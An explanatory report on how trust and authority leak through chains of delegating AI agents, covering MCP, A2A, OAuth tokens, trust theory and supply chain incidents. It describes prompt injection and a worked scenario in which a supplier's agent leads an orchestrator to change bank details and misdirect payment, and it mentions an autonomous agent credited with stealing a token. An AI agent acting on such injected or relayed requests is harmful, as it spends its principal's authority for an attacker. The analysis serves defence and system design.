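# Transitive trust failures in chains of delegating AI agents

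## What is passed along a chain of delegation

Transitive trust means trusting a party because someone you trust does, without deciding for yourself. Organisations depend on it. For example, a clerk pays an invoice because a manager forwarded it, and the manager forwarded it because it came from a supplier's usual address. This is usually a sensible way to save work, but it fails when something false or hostile enters at one point and everyone further along acts on it because it came from someone they trust.

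AI systems have begun to hand work to one another. A delegation chain is a sequence in which one party hands a task to another, which may hand part of it on again. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the chain acts. When the intermediaries are software, a task can run from the first instruction to the final payment without anyone reading what they pass to one another.

### Agents and sub-agents

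A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The software carries out these steps with tools, which are ordinary functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment.

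For a larger job, one agent, called the orchestrator, may divide the work among other agents, called sub-agents. In Anthropic's agent software, according to the company's documentation, the orchestrator writes each sub-agent a prompt in ordinary language. The sub-agent normally receives nothing else from the orchestrator's conversation, though a variant called a fork receives all of it. The sub-agent works separately and returns only its final message, so the orchestrator gets a summary even if the sub-agent opened dozens of files. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, so one instruction from a person can lead to a tree of agents.

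Long chains are still unusual in business. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They found that coding tools already start worker agents for parts of a job, but they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Some companies are further along. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes a root agent at the cloud data firm Eon that routes staff questions to about twenty specialist agents inside one service and to others outside it.

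### Protocols and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port. If a company puts an MCP server in front of its accounting database, for example, any compatible agent can use the database. Its use has grown quickly. Downloads of its developer kits passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

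MCP connects an agent to a tool, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects an agent to another agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces A2A to four objects. An agent card is a file that states what an agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. A message carries text or data to that agent, a task tracks the work through states such as working, completed or failed, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. The calling agent sees none of the other agent's tools, memory or plans. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant's agent placing an urgent order for ingredients. The agent reads the restaurant's stock through MCP and gets prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents through A2A.

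An agent's operator can digitally sign the agent's card so that a caller can check that nobody has altered it. Ghumare stresses in the second part of the same guide that deciding whether to give work to the organisation that signed the card is a separate step.

A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder with a name, a description, a page of instructions and often scripts. The agent reads the name and description at start-up and the full instructions only when a task matches. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources, since a malicious one can direct an agent to send data elsewhere. Whoever writes a skill therefore influences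 every task that uses it, and may be a stranger to the principal.

### Credentials and consent

A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof that a caller may use it, such as a password, a key or a token. A bearer token is a digital credential that works for whoever holds it, including a thief who copies it without the owner noticing. An inherited credential is one that an agent or tool receives from the party that called it or set it up.

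OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Most people have encountered it when an app requested permission to read their calendar. The app sends the user to the account's login service, where the user logs in, sees the requested permissions and clicks "Allow". The login service then issues a token for those permissions only, and the app attaches the token to its requests.

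MCP uses this arrangement for servers that an agent reaches over the web, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) leaves authorisation optional. If a server uses it, the agent sends a bearer token with every request. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token, so a token issued for the calendar should not work at the bank.

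That rule governs where a token can be sent, but not what happens when the agent holding it delegates. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the consent page suits one person approving one program. If agent A holds the token, gives part of the job to B, and B calls C, then either B and C reuse A's token and can do everything A can, or they have no token and nothing records on whose authority they act. Its author is developing a competing kind of token and so has a stake in the gap being real. But the MCP rules support the description, because they define roles for a client, a server, a login service and the owner of the data, but none for a second agent.

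*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation establishes whether that caller may take this action, for this person and this task. An agent with a valid token can pass the first check and still not be authorised to take the action it is attempting.

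### Three attacks

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that might lead an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the document with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

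The other two do not require AI. In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a supplier, its software or its access to reach the supplier's customers. The attacker can then use the access that customers had good reason to give the supplier.

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business mailbox to obtain money or data. A typical message appears to come from a known supplier and asks the customer to send the next payment to a new account. The fraud depends on a person believing the sender, so it can succeed even when all the customer's computers are working correctly.

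### Authority, requests and reports

A party in a delegation chain can pass on three things: authority, requests and reports. Authority is the set of actions a party is permitted to take, usually passed on as a credential. A relayed request is an instruction that reaches an agent through another agent. A relayed report is a claim or summary that arrives the same way, without the original evidence.

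Credentials, requests and reports need to be separated because each calls for a different check. The receiver has to check whether a credential allows its holder to take the action, whether the principal wanted what a request asks for, and whether the claim in a report is true. Passing one check doesn't establish the others, because a genuine token can accompany a forged instruction and an honest agent can pass on a false claim.

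Surapani and colleagues make a similar distinction. They keep one map of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. The second map covers both instructions and claims, which are worth separating because an agent can refuse an instruction far more easily than it can check a claim whose evidence it never received. Some things belong on both maps, such as a mailbox, which an agent needs permission to read and which contains text written by strangers. On their account, prompt injection is a case where such text gains the user's authority.

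Eon's experience shows how easily one of the three can be passed on without the others. When the company put some of its agents behind A2A, the text of questions and answers was passed on, but the protocol had no standard place for the identity of the person asking. Without it, the remote agent would have answered as a generic service, regardless of what that person's role entitled them to see. Answers also arrived without their evidence. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" gave no indication of which tables it came from, how fresh they were or what counted as success, and the orchestrator repeated the number as fact. When a remote agent failed and sent back an error with no text, the orchestrator sometimes failed to detect this and answered from what it already had. Eon wrote its own extension to carry the query and its sources. This is one company's account, but it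 describes faults that its own engineers had to repair.

The categories can also mix. A report can contain a sentence that reads like an order, so Anthropic's software scans a sub-agent's final message for text that imitates system instructions. It flags or defuses any it finds but leaves the wording in place. Ghumare warns that if an agent sends a credential inside an ordinary message, every agent along the chain can read it.

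### An invoice, from mailbox to bank

Suppose a manufacturer has automated its bill payments. A finance manager tells an orchestrator to pay valid invoices when they fall due. The orchestrator has three sub-agents: one reads invoices, one edits supplier records (including bank details), and one makes payments of up to $50,000 each. A parts supplier runs its own agent, which the orchestrator contacts through A2A.

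| Link | Authority passed on | Request | Report that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager to orchestrator | Access to the finance systems, through an OAuth consent page | Pay valid invoices when due | A weekly list of payments |
| Orchestrator to invoice-reading agent | Read access to the accounts mailbox | Extract the details of new invoices | Supplier, amount, due date, bank account |
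| Orchestrator to supplier-records agent | Permission to edit supplier records | Change a supplier's bank details | "Record updated" |
| Orchestrator to payment agent | A token for the bank's payment tool, up to 50,000 dollars a payment | Pay this supplier 18,400 dollars | A payment reference |
| Orchestrator to supplier's agent | None inside the company | Confirm the delivery and the invoice | "Parts shipped Monday. We have changed banks; the new account is as follows" |

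The trouble could start in the last cell. The orchestrator turns the supplier's claim about its bank into a request to the records agent, which edits the record and reports success. When the next invoice falls due, the payment agent looks up the account and sends 18,400 dollars to it. If the claim was false, the money has gone to a thief, even though no agent exceeded its permissions. The 50,000-dollar limit doesn't restrict where the money goes. The payment agent can confirm that the request came from the orchestrator, but it can't tell that the account number came from outside the company, because no agent passed that information along.

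O'Reilly's article describes a similar arrangement with a payer, a bookkeeping agent and a banking agent. Only the banking agent is authorised to move money, and it only has to check that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. This is good practice for handling authority, but in the case of the changed account, the check would succeed and the payment would still go to the wrong account.

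Authority can fail without any false claim about a bank. Suppose the orchestrator lends its own token to the invoice-reading agent instead of giving it a narrower one (narrowing authority at each handover is called attenuation). An invoice containing a prompt injection might then lead that agent to edit supplier records or start a payment. A link's reach is everything an attacker can do after compromising it, and here the reach of an agent that reads documents would extend to the bank. The six cyber agencies describe a comparable hypothetical scenario, close to what companies are building. A procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and finance, and other agents rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent at work. The agencies class this as a confused deputy, a party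 with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

The manufacturer's control over each agent also depends on who owns that agent. The manufacturer can change the settings of its own four agents immediately, but it has only the control over the supplier's agent that its contract provides. Reid and colleagues observe that there may be no agreed rules at all for dealing with an unknown agent on the open web.

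### What the evidence can show

Theory can establish whether a rule for passing on authority is safe under stated assumptions, but finding out how often real companies meet those assumptions requires evidence from practice. Incident reports show that a path from one organisation into another existed and that somebody used it, sometimes with a known loss. They don't reliably show how often this happens, because many victims don't report incidents and failed attempts leave little trace.

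Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Researchers might send the payment agent the same instruction from the orchestrator and from a stranger, and compare how often it pays. However, the company in such a test is artificial, and newer models may behave differently. Audits examine what people have published or installed, such as skills, MCP servers and the permissions attached to them. An audit can find exposed tokens without showing that anyone stole them. Tests of defences measure how much a safeguard reduces successful attacks and how much ordinary work it blocks. Their results hold for the attacks tested, and an attacker who has studied the safeguard may well do better.

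## Theory: when trust can and cannot be passed on

Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Carol. They were worried about systems in which Bob can add to the things Alice is trusting without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge, which they called "unintensional transitivity". In such systems, Alice can no longer limit the risks she takes, because Bob's decisions expose her to some of them.

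### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Christianson (2013) argues in *Living in an Impossible World* that people rely on trust when they need to act and don't know enough, so trust always involves risk. He borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which someone in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall may feel safe, but not because of trust. On this account, a system should demand as little trust from its users as possible.

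Formally, A trusts B about X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A also believes X. This requires A to think that B is honest, meaning that B believes what B says, and competent, meaning that what B believes is true. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) illustrates the difference with a finance officer whose honesty nobody doubts but who drinks at lunch. The boss trusts the officer to be honest, but doesn't trust the figures the officer produces in the afternoon.

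Christianson then tries to prove that trust is transitive and looks for the step that fails. Alice hears Carol say X. She reasons that if Bob knew Carol had said X, he would believe it, since he trusts Carol. Alice considers Bob competent, so she believes X herself. The proof never uses Bob's honesty, which is a sign that something is wrong with it.

In the counterexample, adapted from the 1996 paper, Carol holds the backup key to Bob's online account and is about to lose power for good while Bob is offline. She can publish the key so that Bob can still get in, or destroy it so that nobody else can get in. Bob has told her privately which he prefers. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of digits, and Bob understands from this that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice would be wrong to believe that the string is the key, even though she trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol,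 and Bob has said nothing to Alice. Her mistake would be to assume that Carol's statement meant the same to Bob as it did to her.

Reliance works differently from trust. Harbison points out that if A relies on B for something, and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, even if A never agreed to this or heard of C. But reliance need not involve trust. In one of Christianson's examples, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software based on tests that Carol ran. If the tests are public and Alice has the skill, she can rerun them instead of taking the results on trust.

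Many security engineers use "transitive trust" for what Harbison would call reliance. Columbia University's *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. The two groups disagree more about the word than about the danger. The engineers are describing how A ends up relying on C in a badly confined system, while Christianson and Harbison deny that A's trust in B gives A any reason to accept that reliance.

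The number of authorities a user has to trust can grow quickly. In Christianson's example, Edwina has never met George and wants his public key, a number that lets her check his digital signatures. Neither her local certification authority nor the top authority above it knows the key, but a third authority in another branch of the tree does. To accept the key, Edwina has to assume that the top authority trusts the third one. Other users have to make the same assumption about other pairs of authorities, so every user ends up trusting every authority in the tree.

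### Trust for a stated purpose

Audun Jøsang, who works on systems for computing trust and reputation, starts instead from the fact that people do act on recommendations, and that online markets would work less well if they couldn't. In *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), he therefore asks under what conditions trust can be passed on.

The main condition is that everyone in the chain must trust the next person for the same purpose. Suppose Bob is Alice's babysitter and Eric is Bob's mechanic. Alice's trust in Bob as a babysitter gives her no reason to leave her child with Eric, or even to let Eric repair her car. Jøsang also separates trust in someone's ability to do a job from trust in someone's ability to recommend a person for it. In a valid chain, the last link is trust in doing the job and every earlier link is trust in recommending. So if Alice asks Bob for a mechanic, Bob asks Claire,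 and Claire recommends Eric, Alice can reasonably take her car to Eric, provided she trusts Bob's recommendations and Bob trusts Claire's.

Christianson also has a garage example, in which a recommendation fails even though it is honest and the purpose matches. Bob gets excellent service from Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice, not knowing that his treatment is special. Carol treats him well because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

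Jøsang's second condition is that trust should weaken at each step. He represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the standard version of his method, belief along a chain is the product of the beliefs at each link. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Claire and Claire trusts Eric, each with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. Alice's belief in Eric is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and the remaining 0.27 is uncertainty. After five such links, belief falls to about 0.59.

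A bearer token works as well for the fifth holder as for the first, and a sentence such as "the supplier has changed banks" reads the same after five retellings. Unless somebody designs the system so that trust weakens at each step, the last agent in a chain has no sign that it should be less sure than the first. Jøsang recommends basing recommendations on first-hand experience and passing on the original unaltered, so that each listener can discount it. Otherwise one person's opinion may arrive by several routes and look like several opinions.

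### The confused deputy

Authority raises a separate problem. The classic account, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records.

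One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the request. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Banning the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed, while banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

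Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

In the manufacturer's payment system, the orchestrator can be confused in the same way. The finance manager gave it authority to have supplier records changed, and it decides what to change partly from the supplier's agent's messages. If whoever wanted a change had to supply the permission for it, a message from the supplier's agent would fail because that agent has no permission inside the company. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and then somebody inside the company has to decide to use the company's authority to update the record. Capabilities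 make that decision visible, but they don't show whether it is right.

### Speaking for someone else

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber, 1992) gave engineers a precise way to describe delegated authority. In the paper's terms, A "speaks for" B if a listener may treat anything A says as if B had said it. For example, a key may speak for a laptop, and the laptop for the employee logged in to it. The relation is transitive by design, so the key also speaks for the employee.

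The system requires consent, because only B, or someone who already speaks for B, can declare that A speaks for B. But allowing those who already speak for B to make this declaration brings back Christianson and Harbison's problem. If the finance manager lets the orchestrator speak for her, and the orchestrator lets a sub-agent speak for it, then the sub-agent speaks for the manager, who may not know it exists. Harbison calls this hidden delegation and lists detecting it among the main difficulties.

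Lampson and his colleagues also provided a more careful form, in which a request comes from "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. A bank could then accept payment requests from "the payment agent for the finance manager" and refuse them from either one alone. With a shared bearer token, the bank can't tell these cases apart, because it sees the same token whoever sends it.

### Three rules for authority and reach

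To compare ways of delegating, let A_0 be the set of actions that the first agent in a chain may take, and let A_k be the set that an agent reached after k handovers may take.

If every agent uses the same bearer token, then

A_k = A_0

for every k. In the invoice example, an invoice-reading agent that borrows the orchestrator's token may read the mailbox, edit supplier records and make payments. So may any helper that the reading agent starts, such as one that extracts text from scanned pages.

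With attenuation, each agent receives only what its giver had and its own task needs. If T_k is the set of actions that the task at step k needs, then

A_k = A_(k-1) ∩ T_k

where the symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". The reading agent's task needs only the mailbox, so A_1 is permission to read the mailbox. Its helper needs one attachment, so A_2 is permission to open that attachment. If the helper asks for permission to make payments, the rule refuses, because the reading agent had no such permission to give. Authority can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. Several kinds of token put this rule into practice.

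The rule depends on who decides what a task needs. An attacker can't enlarge T_k by sending an invoice if a person fixes T_k in advance, but can influence it if the orchestrator works it out while reading the invoice. The rule also treats each action separately. A limit of $50,000 a payment permits twenty payments of $50,000, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. They also note that delegation can branch and merge, so an agent may receive authority from two sources. That agent is in the position of Hardy's compiler, and the rule holds only if it keeps the two sets of authority separate.

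Requests need a third rule. Draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second will act on the first one's requests. An attacker who controls agent i can then use the authority of every agent that the arrows lead to:

Reach(i) = the union of A_j, for agent i itself and every agent j that can be reached from it

The table applies this to the invoice example. In the first two columns, the orchestrator gives orders and takes none from the other agents. In the third, it also acts on requests in their messages.

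| Agent the attacker controls | Shared token, requests refused | Narrowed tokens, requests refused | Narrowed tokens, requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read, edit, pay | Read, edit, pay | Read, edit, pay |
| Invoice-reading agent | Read, edit, pay | Read | Read, edit, pay |
| Supplier-records agent | Read, edit, pay | Edit | Read, edit, pay |
| Payment agent | Read, edit, pay | Pay | Read, edit, pay |
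| Supplier's agent | Nothing | Nothing | Read, edit, pay |

Narrowing the tokens protects the company in the second column but hardly at all in the third. The supplier's agent has no authority inside the company, but it can reach everything if the orchestrator does what it asks. A security review limited to tokens would miss this.

The formula gives the worst case, in which every agent accepts every request that comes along an arrow. But a list of permitted actions can understate the damage. An attacker who can both edit bank details and trigger payments can send the company's money anywhere, which neither permission would allow alone.

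### The odds that a chain fails

The Columbia slide states that a network of trust is as secure as its weakest link. When any one failure is enough to cause harm, the arithmetic is worse than that. Suppose that each of the five agents in the invoice example has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all five escape is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4%. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 9.6%, nearly five times the figure for any single link. (The 2% is an assumption for the sake of the sum, not an estimate for real agents.)

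The reach table shows how a failure would raise the chance that an attacker gains the power to pay. With narrowed tokens and requests refused, the attacker must take over the payment agent or the orchestrator, and the chance of one or the other is 4.0%. If the company's four agents share a token, the chance rises to 7.8%. If the orchestrator accepts requests from everyone, including the supplier's agent, it is the full 9.6%.

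These figures assume that the agents fail independently. Suppose instead that the only danger is a tool all five share, which has a 2% chance of being compromised each year. The chance of any failure falls from 9.6% to 2%, but all five agents now fail together. The chance that five independent agents all fail in the same year is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion, so the shared tool makes that outcome roughly six million times more likely. The average number of compromised agents is 0.1 a year in both cases.

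The figure that matters depends on what the agents are for. If they work in sequence and one failure can spoil the result, the company should look at the chance of at least one failure. If some of them are there to check the others, the chance that they fail together matters more. Two independent checkers, each with a 2% failure rate, would both miss a fraud 0.04% of the time. If both depend on the same compromised database, the rate is 2%, the same as with one checker.

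Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case of a shared tool in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in when it compiled the program that checks passwords at login. A second alteration made the compiler add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code, the version that people read. Inspecting the source of either program would reveal nothing wrong, but the altered compiler would still add both changes to the next compiler built from that clean source. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself.

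Few people can follow that advice, and a company that buys AI agents certainly can't. But the lecture identifies an assumption in the sums above, which is that the inspectors don't rely on whatever has been compromised. Adding inspectors reduces the risk only if that is true. If an agent uses the same model, skill and search tool as the agent whose work it reviews, its approval is weak evidence.

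### Trust in permissions and trust in claims

All three rules concern what agents may do. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this authorisation trust and distinguish it from information trust. Authorisation trust is about whether an agent stays within its permissions over several handovers. Information trust is about whether others can trace and verify messages, tool results and evidence. They observe that one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence or grounds for making a payment.

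Narrowing credentials helps with the first kind but not the second. Suppose the manufacturer narrows every credential as far as possible, so that the records agent may edit only the parts supplier's bank details and the payment agent may make only one payment of $18,400 to the account on record. A false report that the supplier had changed banks would still send that payment to a thief. The narrowed credentials would allow both the edit and the payment, because the task requires both.

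The same gap appears if an attacker takes over the records agent. With narrowed tokens, the table lists only "edit" as that agent's reach, so it can't make a payment itself. But it can change the account number in a record, and the payment agent, which takes the number from that record, will then send the money to the new account. The reach formula follows requests and permissions, so it misses harm that passes through data another agent trusts.

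A digital signature doesn't establish that the signed information is correct. Christianson gives the example of a telephone company that posts account numbers for customers' payments on a public notice board. Because an attacker might substitute other numbers, the company signs the notice digitally. Customers can then check that the numbers are the ones the company tried to post, but not that the company posted the right ones. Zhu and colleagues favour shared tamper-evident records for agent networks, but they similarly accept that such a record can't establish that the information in it is true.

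Claims therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on whoever makes them. If a supplier appears to have changed banks, the company might phone it on a number it has held for years. Jøsang's warning about second-hand opinions also applies here. If the orchestrator asks the records agent to confirm the new account, the records agent will look it up and agree, because the orchestrator told it to enter that account.

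### How much transitivity an organisation needs

One objection is that no large organisation could work if everyone had to judge everyone else for themselves, since even 20 agents form 190 pairs. On this view, accepting other people's judgement is what defines an organisation. An accounts clerk, for example, doesn't interview the parts supplier, and the company would soon stop buying parts if the clerk had to.

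Christianson largely agrees. Nobody can inspect every distant part of a system, and a user who makes no trust assumptions can't complete any worthwhile transaction. Christianson argues against what he calls promiscuous transitivity, in which Bob's decision to trust someone automatically binds Alice. By contrast, a philosophical essay, *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, treats trust that works as it should as both mutual and transitive. That may describe a close-knit team, but it doesn't describe a company's relationship with a supplier's agent that it first connected to through a protocol last week.

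In practice, organisations pass trust on under conditions they have agreed beforehand. Harbison mentions authority to approve invoices up to a set amount. Similarly, the manufacturer could have its accounts department pay any supplier that purchasing has approved, up to $50,000, into the bank account that purchasing has verified. This answers most of the objection, because the clerk still saves work by relying on purchasing, but the company has chosen to rely on purchasing for this purpose, and the rule does not cover a message announcing a new bank account.

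Conditions on trust don't solve the whole problem, because somebody has to write each one, and work stops whenever a case falls outside it. A company that requires a phone call for every change of address as well as every change of bank may find its staff skipping the calls. A company is also limited in what it can ask of others. Christianson notes that organisations are often unwilling to reveal whom they trust, for commercial or privacy reasons, so the manufacturer may never learn which outside services the supplier's agent uses.

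Christianson concludes from that reticence that the parties to a system don't have to agree on why it is safe, so long as each has its own good reason to think so. The supplier can rely on its software vendor, and the manufacturer can rely on its phone call. But neither should trust newcomers by default and withdraw that trust only when they misbehave, because someone with a bad record online can return under a new name, and so can an agent.

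### From possible paths to likely ones

The theory can show that a path exists from a supplier's message to the company's bank, but not how often an agent will follow it. Hardy's operating system applied fixed rules, so the same request would have had the same result every time. An agent built on a language model may refuse a suspicious request and later accept a reworded version of it.

One way to allow for this is to put a probability on each arrow. Suppose the orchestrator acts on 30% of hostile requests from the supplier's agent, and the payment agent accepts 90% of what the orchestrator then passes on. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 96% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the orchestrator acted on 1% of hostile requests instead of 30%, at least one of the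 ten attempts would succeed less than 9% of the time.

Formal models of trust are a poor guide to how often agents accept requests. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012), in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, concede that every mathematical rule proposed for passing trust on, including Jøsang's own, is ad hoc, and that simple models will predict human behaviour rather badly. There is no reason to expect them to do better with language models. Researchers have to measure acceptance rates by sending agents requests and counting how many they carry out.

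## Supply chain incidents: access inherited from a compromised supplier

Customers install a software supplier's updates without reading the code, and often give its products the passwords and tokens they need to work. Investigators and victims of four supply chain attacks between 2020 and 2026 published enough detail to trace each attack step by step.

### SolarWinds: a signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers were inside SolarWinds' systems by September 2019, and the company could not establish how they had got in. They installed software on the machines that built Orion from its source code. During each build, this software replaced one source file with an altered copy and then restored the original, so the code that SolarWinds' developers read looked clean, as in Thompson's compiler lecture. SolarWinds signed the altered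 program and began offering it to customers on 26 March 2020.

SolarWinds trusted its build machines and signed the Orion update they produced. Customers trusted the signature, which correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds. The update was a working copy of Orion that also contained a backdoor, and it had all the network access customers normally gave Orion.

In a filing with the US securities regulator that December, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The hidden code waited for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose which customers to exploit further. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those exploited, and SolarWinds later put the total at fewer than 100. On either count, that is about one percent or less of the customers who received the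 code.

The attackers soon stopped depending on Orion for access to those organisations. They stole administrators' credentials and, in some cases, the key that an organisation's login system used to confirm employees' identities. With that key, they could pose as any employee and read email stored in cloud services.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the attack while investigating a break-in to its own systems. An employee had told the security team that a second phone registered to their login belonged to somebody else. FireEye traced the intruders to Orion, told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020 and published its findings the next day, almost nine months after the first poisoned update. The US government ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over the internet address that the hidden code contacted and used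 it to switch off many of the copies, but this did not stop intruders who had already set up other ways in.

### 3CX: one supplier's software opens another's

3CX makes phone software for businesses. In March 2023 its desktop app, signed by 3CX and delivered as a normal update, contained malicious code. 3CX hired the security firm Mandiant, which reported the following month that the attack had begun with a different supplier.

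That supplier, Trading Technologies, had retired its futures trading program, X_TRADER, in 2020 but still offered it for download in 2022. By then, attackers had hidden a back door in the installer, which had a valid Trading Technologies signature. A 3CX employee installed the program on a personal computer, and the attackers copied the employee's 3CX login from there. They used the login to enter 3CX's network and worked their way to the systems that built the Windows and Mac versions of the app. Mandiant linked the attackers to North Korea and said it had not before seen one software supply chain attack lead to another.

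The employee trusted Trading Technologies' signature, 3CX trusted the employee's login, and customers trusted 3CX. A dentist's office with a 3CX phone system therefore relied on the security of a discontinued trading program without, in Harbison's terms, trusting it.

The attackers went unnoticed for at least three months after the employee installed X_TRADER. Customers' security software began flagging the phone app on 22 March 2023, but some customers suspected a false alarm because the app was signed and came from 3CX. A week later, the security company CrowdStrike publicly identified the attack. 3CX told customers to remove the app and use the browser version, and GitHub took down a repository that the malicious code depended on.

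3CX claimed about 600,000 customer companies, but that figure is not a count of infections. The antivirus company Kaspersky found the attackers' more capable follow-up tool on fewer than ten of the machines it could observe, and reported that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency firms. As with SolarWinds, the attackers seem to have reached many companies in order to exploit a few.

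### Salesloft Drift: one supplier holding everyone's tokens

Drift is an AI chat tool owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of sales, contacts and support requests. An administrator approves the connection on an OAuth consent page, and Drift stores the resulting token.

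Salesloft published Mandiant's findings on the theft in September 2025. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a user of their own. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that its customers had granted. Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account. According to a Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

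*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Salesforce accepted the attackers' requests because the tokens were genuine and the customers had approved Drift. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would not have helped, because someone who holds a token doesn't need to log in again. The attackers used a script to export accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases from one customer after another.

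The attackers wanted this data mainly for the passwords and keys inside it. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched the exports for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service, and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Customer records can contain these because people who ask for technical help often paste in logs and settings, and sometimes a working key. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 tokens for its own service in its stolen support data and replaced them. Anyone who could read support cases could therefore gain access to systems that Drift had never connected to. As of late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating.

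Salesloft first warned customers on 19 August. The next day, it and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and the thefts then stopped, according to Google. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both could be true, given how many customers Salesforce has.

Salesloft initially believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had found that on 9 August the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. A customer that had checked only its Salesforce logs would have missed any access through Drift's other connections.

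### From Trivy to LiteLLM: an incomplete change of locks

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Developers usually run it automatically when they build a new version of their product, on a system that may also hold the credentials for publishing it. The developers of LiteLLM, a popular open-source library, used Trivy this way. LiteLLM lets a program call models from many AI companies through one interface, so its users often keep their keys to those companies on the machine where it runs.

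The first theft took place in late February 2026. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows and stole a privileged access token. The security company Snyk found that the token covered Aqua's whole GitHub organisation and that at least 33 workflows used it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attacks to the criminal group TeamPCP.

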